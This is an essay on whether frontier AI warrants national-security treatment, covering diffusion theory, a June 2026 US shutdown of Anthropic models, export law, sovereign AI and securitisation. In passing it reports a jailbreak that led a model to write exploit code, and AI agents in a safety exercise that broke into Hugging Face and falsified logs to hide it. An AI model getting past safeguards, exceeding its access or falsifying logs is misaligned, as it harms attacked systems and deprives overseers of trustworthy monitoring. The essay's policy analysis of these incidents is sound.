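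AI as a whole therefore has no single score. Ding and Dafoe write that around 1990 four influential American reports called biotechnology critical, mostly with medicine in mind, and that none examined whether existing federal funding was enough. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, thought private biomedical research was doing well and suggested shifting public money towards farming, chemicals and waste treatment. Anyone who calls AI strategic likewise has to make the case separately for each use.

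### How electricity changed armed forces

The missing factor in nationalization could come from how general-purpose technologies spread. Jeffrey Ding's theory of great-power competition is about diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across an economy. In his theory, the country that adopts a technology most widely and uses it well gains the most, even if another country invented it. Economists had found, for example, that computers raised productivity more in the United States than in rival industrial countries, partly because American universities adapted better to the demand for computing skills.

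Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply this idea to armed forces, using electricity as their example. A technology needs more than widespread use to count as general-purpose. Screws are used across the economy, but only to fasten things. Electricity had many different uses, and it worked best when people changed other things around it. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

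Electricity's military effects were just as varied. Searchlights guarded harbours at night, and the telegraph helped Prussia mobilise quickly in 1870. By 1914 about half the ships in Britain's battle fleet could fire all their guns from one central trigger. British radio intelligence tracked German vessels in the First World War and helped defeat the U-boats. Electric power also made factories more productive, which mattered in long wars. Britain had 154 aircraft in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

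Inventors and journalists at the time instead predicted death rays and machines that would kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding and Dafoe think that forecasts about AI weapons may be wrong in the same way, and that communications, intelligence, logistics and decision-making will matter more than weapons.

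The effects also came late. Practical dynamos existed in the 1870s, but electricity did little to raise American factory productivity until the 1920s. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers feared that orders from shore would weaken their authority at sea. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of all, did not arrive until the Second World War.

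Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to find out why some armed forces gained more from electricity than others. Russia's military worked hard at electrification. It paid for research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. Its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send officers to study them. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and few trained people, and it imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. In 1914, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could learn the Russian marching orders, and they took 100,000 prisoners.

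Russia was also poorer than Britain, which might explain the difference without any theory of diffusion. To check this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed a small group of specialists but no nationwide electrical industry. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war. The comparison is clever but imperfect, since Russia depended on Germany for the engines of those submarines too, and two countries and two technologies are too few to rule out many other explanations. Still, it offers a possible reason why a technology that anyone can buy might benefit some nations far more than others, which is that the skills and supporting industries stay at home even when the product is sold abroad.

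### Adoption or a race for the best model

If diffusion determines who gains, a government should care less about owning the best model and more about how many people can use a good one. Ding and Dafoe think armed forces need links to a large pool of ordinary AI engineers more than they need star researchers. In 1899 Congress merged the US Navy's engineers with its other officers, on the principle that every naval officer had to be something of an engineer.

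Training also has the kind of externality covered by the strategic-asset test. Fiske complained that most of the sailors who became good at electrical work left for civilian jobs. The Navy paid for their training, but colleges and companies benefited. An organisation in that position will train too few people, though the nation may be better off when the people it trains leave.

Adoption also requires usable computing capacity. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how fast a country can run AI models of a given quality, and how long it would take to redirect that capacity to national purposes in an emergency. A country could have the top-ranked model and still do poorly on both measures.

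Organisations may be harder to change than skills or computing. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depended mainly on assimilation, comparing a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Horowitz makes the same point with aircraft carriers. Britain invented them in 1918 but saw them mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships, while the United States and Japan used them as floating airfields and changed naval warfare. He suspects that the US military repeated Britain's mistake when it declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier by itself, and instead bought a refuelling drone to support crewed aircraft.

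This is hard to reconcile with a strategy built around secrecy. Aschenbrenner wants strict security at American laboratories because he expects a lead of months or years to be decisive. If the gains arrive over decades, the theft of a model harms its owner less, because the thief still needs engineers and organisations that can use it. Denying technology to rivals can also backfire. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking equipment. Export controls could slow China, but they could also hand sales and experience to European and Japanese competitors.

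However, the theory explains benefits that depend on large numbers of skilled people and doesn't account for harms that need only a few. Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas, and give cybersecurity as their example. A small group with a model that finds software flaws can use it without waiting for its country to retrain its engineers. A government could therefore promote wide use of ordinary models and still support restrictions on a few dangerous abilities.

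Most of the measures that promote diffusion are also familiar, such as technical education, research funding and better procurement. Horowitz answers the argument that only a government can coordinate investment in AI with the example of the Soviet Union, whose central planners were good at perfecting existing technologies but poor at real innovation. He thinks the state should pay for basic research and leave most of the economy to the market, while the Pentagon specifies and funds what it alone needs. Russia's failure supports the same conclusion, since a determined military could not make up for a weak civilian industry. The breadth of AI's uses may well justify a president's attention, but very few of these measures require exceptional powers.

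### Is AI spreading faster than electricity did?

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI to the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They concede in a note that adoption may be getting faster, citing evidence that recent general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity.

AI has reached individual users quickly. Pruet and colleagues estimate that roughly one in ten people worldwide were using large AI models in February 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT launched. Many of them needed only a device and an internet connection they already had, whereas a factory owner switching to electricity in 1900 had to install motors and rebuild. Training a model takes enormous computing power, but Horowitz notes that running it takes far less.

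The number of users is weak evidence of how far firms and governments have changed the way they work, though. Ding and Dafoe would not say that an army had adopted electricity because it owned one dynamo, and similarly, a government has not adopted AI just because an official drafts letters with a chatbot. Congress evidently thinks the Pentagon is adopting AI too slowly, since many of the AI provisions in the defence act for 2026 were meant to speed this up.

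Returns have also lagged behind capacity. Pruet and colleagues estimate that in a single day, the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet they find that nobody has worked out how to use that much text to change the foundations of national power. Either the models are not good enough, or their users are repeating the early factory owners' mistake. Even in science, where hopes are highest, they found very few measurements of what AI has contributed. Economists faced the same puzzle in the 1980s, when computers were widespread but their effect did not show up in productivity statistics.

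Slow returns so far do not rule out a sudden rise later, because the computer puzzle eventually resolved. They are also no reason for governments to wait. Pruet and colleagues observe that much of the argument about when far more capable AI will arrive is now over whether it will take two years or ten, and that security institutions change too slowly to be ready in either case.

Faster diffusion could make AI more or less strategic, depending on where it happens. If AI spreads quickly within one country and slowly in its rivals, both its importance and its nationalization rise. If it spreads quickly everywhere, AI becomes more important to each country but gives none of them much advantage, so its strategic score could fall even when its importance is highest.

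## The case from dependence on foreign models

A country can adopt AI widely without controlling any of it. Outside the United States and China, most people who use frontier models send their requests to servers run by foreign companies. Their countries depend on a continuing supply that another government may be able to stop, as Germany once depended on nitrates from Chile.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) bases a national security argument on this position. Frontier models are becoming useful for defending power grids, hospitals and government networks, and the state that hosts the developer can withdraw them within days. Attackers can get similar capability by downloading open-weight models, tricking closed ones or opening ordinary commercial accounts. A country could therefore lose the best tools for defence while its enemies keep tools nearly as good for attack.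 Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, published without peer review to keep up with events. They think the exposure will grow as models become more capable, but do not call it a present emergency.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, made a broader claim in a speech in October 2026. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes him calling dependence on foreign technology "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". He reasoned that voters control technology through the state, so if the state has no meaningful control, voters have none either. This argument would apply equally to a foreign payment network or social media site, so it does not show that frontier AI needs special attention. The case for special attention rests mostly on what happened in June.

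### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before either model went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

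The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Companies that used Fable through the big cloud platforms also lost access, some of which had built it into their daily work.

The reported trigger was a discovery at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

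The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company ran those tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but the government's letter contained no technical details to compare with them. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter referred to a risk that military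 intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and that the controls on Fable remained. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for tests.

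The days after 26 June may be the most instructive for foreign governments. Until then everyone had lost the same models, so no country gained on another. The second letter restored Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. The harm now fell more heavily on other countries than on the United States, so it had what Ding and Dafoe call a high degree of nationalization.

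### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department normally controls exports by publishing a rule for a whole class of goods. It can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The June letter cited two legal grounds. One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The other was a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence users in listed countries. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, found no precedent for applying these grounds to every foreign person in every country.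 The department also did not hold a formal review with other agencies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the law did not require one.

It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. If a programmer in Paris asks Fable to check some code, her question goes to a server and an answer comes back, but the model weights stay where they are. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only the employees who handle them. Particular answers, such as instructions for an attack, might count as controlled technology, but that would justify blocking only those answers, not the whole service. The June letter went further and covered any use of the running model.

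The department had previously taken a different view of remote use. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that a foreigner who uses a program over the internet without receiving its code does not receive an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to such use, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

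The government's best counterargument is that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because a developer can train its own model on huge numbers of the first model's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that programmers can also, with great effort, reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, since Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of distilling its models.

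An earlier rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, had avoided this difficulty. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It also gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips and models, gave countries under arms embargoes almost none, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

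The 2025 rule would not have affected the programmer in Paris, because it covered the transfer of weights and she never receives any. Unlike the June letter, the rule also had a published threshold and a list of favoured countries, so governments could see in advance how it would apply to them.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Even a clear win would give foreign users only limited protection, because Congress could pass a law granting the department that authority.

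### Weaponised interdependence

After the shutdown, President Macron warned that governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Asked about the shutdown in the House of Lords, a British minister pointed to £1.6 billion of public investment in domestic AI, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. That early access helped Britain look for risks but did not keep the models running for British users.

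Several commentators expected China to benefit. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, wrote that customers in Europe and Asia were turning to less erratic suppliers. The evidence for this shift is thin. Fortune (2026) reported that in the week of the shutdown, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform offering models from many companies, came from Chinese developers. But the shutdown came late on a Friday, so it can hardly explain figures for the whole week. Chinese models were already popular because they were cheap for their quality.

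Woodward and Rogoyski explain the episode with a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state that controls a hub can turn other countries' reliance on it into power over them. Farrell and Newman call this weaponised interdependence. The state can cut others off from the hub (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect). Their examples were financial messaging and the internet's infrastructure. In AI, the hubs are a handful of models and the cloud services that deliver them.

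The theory fits the structure of the industry well. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, according to a Center for a New American Security index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, and all fifty top-ranked models come from the two countries. The panopticon effect is also at least possible. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and a foreign ministry might reasonably worry about who else could demand to see the questions it sends to the model. Nobody has shown that the US government has used such records to spy on allies.

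The June shutdown, however, is a poor example of coercion. Washington asked nothing of its allies in return for restoring access, and American customers lost the models too. Foreign users lost access because of a dispute between the government and a company. The United Arab Emirates' deal is closer to what Farrell and Newman describe, since the country agreed to limit its cooperation with China in exchange for American chips and partnership. The motive makes no difference to a hospital that loses a model, but it matters to diplomats. A government that cuts off its allies by accident may agree to warn them next time, while one that does so to gain leverage probably will not.

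### Two precedents

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, to stop adversaries from keeping their messages secret. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared free software that used them, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. People who expect AI controls to fail often cite this history.

The history of encryption controls is a good guide to open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but a poor guide to Fable. An encryption method can fit on a few printed pages, and once a foreigner has it, nobody can take it back by writing to an American company. Fable ran on servers, so Anthropic could turn it off, and did so within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski add that controls can still do damage before they fail. The encryption controls lasted for years, and a country that spent even one year without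 the best models might fall a long way behind.

Satellite navigation is the closer parallel. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even close allies will pay for duplicates when they can't fully trust a promise of access.

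GPS is a good example of why allies want their own system, but a weaker guide to whether they can get one in AI. A frontier model can fall behind within months, while a navigation system that works today will still be useful in ten years if its satellites are replaced. Europe also had only one Western supplier of satellite navigation, whereas a company that lost Fable could switch to OpenAI or Google the same evening. Having other suppliers gives some protection against a dispute with one developer, but much less against an order to all of them. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that same month at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

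### What a middle power can control

"Sovereign AI" is a loose term for a country's control over the AI it uses. Woodward and Rogoyski ask which parts a state can control and what each would cost. Their figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| What the state would control | What it needs | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Where models run | Domestic data centres serving open-weight or licensed models to government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
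| Data and deployment | Authority over the data going in and out, and legal power to audit systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Skills and testing | People who can evaluate, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Training at the frontier | Vast computing power, electricity and experienced researchers | Over $1 billion for one training run by 2027 |

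Britain or Japan could afford a billion dollars for frontier training, but that figure, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, covers only the hardware and energy for the final run. A developer must also pay for staff, failed experiments and data centres, and must spend again on each new model. The cost of the final run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. If that growth continued and a country budgeted for today's frontier but needed three years to get there, the leaders would by then be spending about 14 times as much (2.4 × 2.4 × 2.4).

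Catching up with an older model keeps getting easier, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A determined state can therefore build something like last year's best model. That may be good enough for sorting alerts, reviewing code or deciding which flaws to fix first, but it is less reassuring against an attacker who has this year's best model.

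Britain has mostly bought the cheaper items in the table. It has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent, Alphabet, owns the most capable models.

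Better-funded national programmes have bought more computing power but remain dependent on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but still relies on American chips and export licences. The European Union wants to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five sites with about 100,000 processors each, but it will import the processors. About 70 percent of the national projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on an American cloud company may then depend on an American company for chips.

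A country that runs AI models on imported chips still depends on foreign suppliers, but it has more time to respond if they cut it off. If a foreign government stops selling chips, the ones already installed keep working, so the country has months or years to respond. Users lose access immediately when a developer withdraws a model that it runs itself.

### How much independence is worth paying for?

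If every middle power buys its own data centres and models, most of them will pay for things their allies already have. Woodward and Rogoyski also fear a wasteful scramble, and suggest that small states share facilities and negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions and advance warning to allies. Dependent countries can bargain because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Britain had adopted a version of this approach before the shutdown. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that AI sovereignty did not mean going it alone, and that a country with leverage had to be an "indispensable partner", as Public Sector Executive reported. A hospital or a bank cannot negotiate guarantees of access for itself,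 which is a good reason for senior ministers to be involved.

Guarantees can fail, however, so a country also needs a fallback. The obvious choice is an open-weight model, and the best of these are Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close enough to the leading closed models to be a serious substitute for general work, though British and American testers found it well behind them at cyberattacks. Relying on Chinese models also carries political risks. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing the next generation, and in July the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A country that depends on American models could therefore find the US limiting its access to both those models and their substitute. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing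 the opposite case in Washington.

The practical answer is to download the weights in advance and keep them, along with the machines to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for K3, so a copy on a hard drive would not help much in an emergency without them. A stored model will also slowly fall behind newer models, and someone will have to check it for hidden faults.

June may also have been a one-off. The government reversed itself in under three weeks, after criticism from customers, members of Congress and security specialists who had lost a useful tool. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse powers once they have tried them, and point to the review of new models that Executive Order 14409 set up. One episode isn't enough to tell who is right, but it shows that the US government can cut off access, which is almost enough to justify a contingency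 plan.

Attackers seldom need frontier AI, and this is the objection that should most affect budgets. Most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched software, default passwords and services left exposed to the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this, and write that a pound spent on the basic security of critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. This is a strong argument against a national attempt to reach the frontier but a much weaker one against a modest fallback, because a hospital that has fixed its passwords may still want a model to help it find the next flaw, and will want it most during an attack.

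## The case against a national security framing

Decisive advantage, breadth and dependence are different reasons for giving frontier AI special treatment. Some critics say this is unnecessary because AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary laws and institutions to cope. Others think a security framing is itself harmful, however capable AI turns out to be. A person can hold either view without the other, and the two are somewhat hard to reconcile.

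### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI needs no exceptional treatment is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe current AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend that governments treat it as one. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that might soon slip out of human control.

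Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, from power, which is the ability to change the world. An AI system gets most of its power from people, who supply money, machinery, legal authority and access to other systems. A model that could plan a brilliant military campaign has little power if the general staff won't act on the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that humans also owe most of their power to tools and knowledge, since people today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors.

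Aschenbrenner's argument moves quickly from superintelligence to military supremacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can intervene between the two by limiting which systems an AI may access, monitoring what it does, and keeping consequential decisions for themselves.

They also expect the step to be slow. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, illustrates the stages with programming. A language model is a new method. Someone has to turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps, and only later do people change their habits, perhaps by expecting software made for them personally. A test of the model measures progress at the first stage and gives little information about the others.

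Epic, a maker of medical records software, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. When outside researchers checked it on real patients, it missed two thirds of the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators and cautious buyers to slow AI adoption most where mistakes are most dangerous, so they think its full effects will take decades.

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor followed the essay with a post, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*. They doubt that AGI will arrive with an unmistakable event like the first nuclear test, which had immediate military consequences. They argue that no threshold of capability will produce sudden effects by itself. If they are right, a government that reaches AGI a few months after a rival loses very little.

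*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow effects do not show that AI is a normal technology, because effects that arrive gradually at first may still eventually go beyond those of any earlier technology. This is a fair objection to the prediction, but a weaker one to the policy. The essay suggests that the policy may be correct because AI is not normal, since America cannot risk slowing down its own defences.

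### Resilience instead of restriction

Governments that worry about dangerous models usually try to limit who has them, through licences, export controls or a ban on open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor call this non-proliferation. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, no matter who has the models.

Part of the case against a national security framing is that a model can know little about its user. A criminal might ask for a polite email telling staff about a new payroll page, which looks like an ordinary office task. The email is fraudulent only because it will link to a fake page that the model never sees. An email filter, a browser warning or a second check on payments is more likely than the model to stop the fraud.

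Critics of this framing also expect restricted capabilities to spread anyway, because building a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. While the restrictions last, everyone relies on a few developers never making a mistake. If someone then steals the weights, a country that relied on secrecy will have few other defences ready.

Resilience would include public research on AI risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and help for software maintainers to use AI before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and open models, so that defenders have a choice of suppliers. Some of this requires substantial state support. Volunteers who maintain free software that banks and hospitals rely on receive almost none of the benefit of making it safer, which is the kind of externality Ding and Dafoe look for. The objection therefore applies more strongly to exceptional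 powers than to attention from the top of government.

The essay isn't an argument against regulation in general either. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend scholarship, the essay's argument doesn't apply to laws about existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### How the argument fares in 2026

The essay came out a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos reveals about the future of cybersecurity* gives the results of independent tests of that model by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, which the institute estimates would take a human team 20 hours.

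The capability came quickly, but that does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never said that capabilities would improve slowly. Their account of adoption, however, does not fit criminals well. Unlike a hospital, a criminal gang has no regulators, purchasing department or patients to protect, so most of the things that slow down legitimate users hardly affect it.

Attackers often stick to old methods that still work. *Mythos memory loss and the part InfoSec keeps missing*, a post on the security company TrustedSec's blog, describes how criminals could once very cheaply rent Blackhole, a kit of ready-made browser attacks. Companies responded by changing insecure default settings. The comparison helps guard against panic, but the kits reused attacks that people had written, while the new models can look for undiscovered flaws.

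The tests also found the kind of weakness the essay would lead readers to expect. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the model does best on widely used open-source code and worst on old or custom-built systems, and it stalled in a simulation of industrial control equipment. This offers some reassurance to operators of power and water plants, but only as long as later models have the same weakness.

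The essay's prediction about defence has held up rather well. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI that finds flaws to favour defenders, who can search their own code before they release it, and Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are consistent with this. However, Mozilla had the model early because Anthropic kept it from almost everyone else. Anthropic was using non-proliferation to allow time for resilience. Combining the two makes more sense than either policy alone if the restriction is short and defenders use the time.

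Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on autonomy. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had applied ordinary controls badly. But they rely on monitoring as one of those controls, and agents that falsify logs undermine it. The claim that ordinary engineering will manage therefore needs evidence from systems of this kind, though the incident doesn't show that AI will escape control for good.

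### How an issue becomes a security issue

The argument that the framing itself does harm draws on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They wanted to explain how an issue leaves ordinary politics, where people argue about budgets and laws, and becomes one on which leaders can act fast, in secret and outside the usual rules.

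Buzan and colleagues use the term "securitising move" for when someone with authority says that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a nation, and that the danger justifies exceptional measures. The move succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it, whether that is a parliament, the public or a small group of officials. Buzan and colleagues generally prefer to keep issues in ordinary politics, and they see treating an issue as a security matter as a sign that ordinary politics has failed.

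Researchers can use the theory to trace how a threat came to justify exceptional powers, but not to determine whether the threat is real, because a warning about a real flood has the same structure as a warning about an imaginary one. Critics who use the theory against AI policy therefore need other evidence that a particular fear is exaggerated.

A hearing in the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 shows the first half of the process. Hendrix (2026) published the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Andy Ogles, the Republican chair, asked the subcommittee to imagine a Chinese state hacker using a model that finds unknown flaws faster than any human team. "In the wrong hands, it is a weapon," he said of such technology. He also warned that foreign copies of American models, without the originals' safeguards,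 could help people build biological weapons.

Yet alarming language does not always lead to exceptional powers, and most of what Ogles wanted was ordinary. He promised to watch how the cybersecurity agency CISA used its early access to models, and called for secure programming practices and for good American open-weight models to compete with the Chinese ones.

Eight days later it did, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter about Fable and Mythos. Very few people had to accept this move, and neither Congress nor the public had a chance to object until the models were already switched off.

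### What secrecy and exceptional powers can cost

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, testified at the same hearing. He works on surveillance, policing and government use of technology. The civil-liberties objection in principle is that once officials can invoke national security, the people affected often can't find out what the government is doing, and so can't challenge it.

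The bulk collection of American telephone records is the standard example of secrecy delaying scrutiny. From 2006 a secret court let the National Security Agency collect them under a law covering records "relevant" to an investigation. Almost nobody outside the government knew of this interpretation until Edward Snowden leaked a court order seven years later, in 2013. After the leak, an official oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

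US policy on frontier models has some of the same features, since the test for "covered" models is classified. Officials have a good reason to hide the details of a hacking test, because attackers could learn from them. They have much less reason to hide how many models they have tested or how often they have asked a developer to wait.

Restrictions can also require surveillance. To comply with an order like the one in June without a shutdown, a developer would have to check the nationality of every customer, including people who only want help with a spreadsheet. Those records would interest police and intelligence agencies for other reasons.

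Another worry is that a few organisations will gain power over everyone else. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, describes Anthropic's restricted launch as creating unequal access. Limiting the most capable models to trusted companies would also protect those companies from smaller competitors. The restriction may still have been right, because releasing the model to everyone would have given it to attackers on the same day. But a company that benefits from a restriction should not decide alone how long it lasts.

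The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, adds that a national security framing can make the armed forces themselves less safe. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that concern about future AI-made biological weapons has distracted policymakers from commercial models already used for intelligence and targeting. These models are trained on data that includes personal information, and enemies can tamper with public data before developers collect it. The paper recommends keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

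Khlaaf and Myers West went further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Engineers of nuclear plants and weapons have long had to show that the chance of a serious failure is below an agreed limit. The paper argues that AI companies and some AI safety groups invoke an arms race to justify replacing such limits with vaguer and weaker tests, so that the military can adopt AI sooner. Outsiders can't easily check whether this has happened in a given programme, because such programmes are secret. But the underlying point is sound, because a rival's progress doesn't make an unreliable system reliable, even if it may be a reason to accept more risk.

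### A race that each side's fear sustains

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing, because it discourages governments from talking to each other and tempts developers to cut corners on safety. Once one side believes the talk and speeds up, the other has a reason to speed up too.

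In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim, by then common in Washington, that China was racing towards superintelligence, and found little evidence for it. Chinese policy seemed to put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but that does not make it a national programme, much as OpenAI's plans in 2020 were not American policy.

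The "missile gap" shows how such a belief can mislead. In 1960 John Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had only a handful of launchers. The United States still deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the following years catching up. Because photographs corrected the mistake, the episode supports inspections as much as calmer language.

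American officials still describe AI in these terms. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that in September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Anyone who believes this will accept almost any risk to avoid losing, including those that worry the people building AI.

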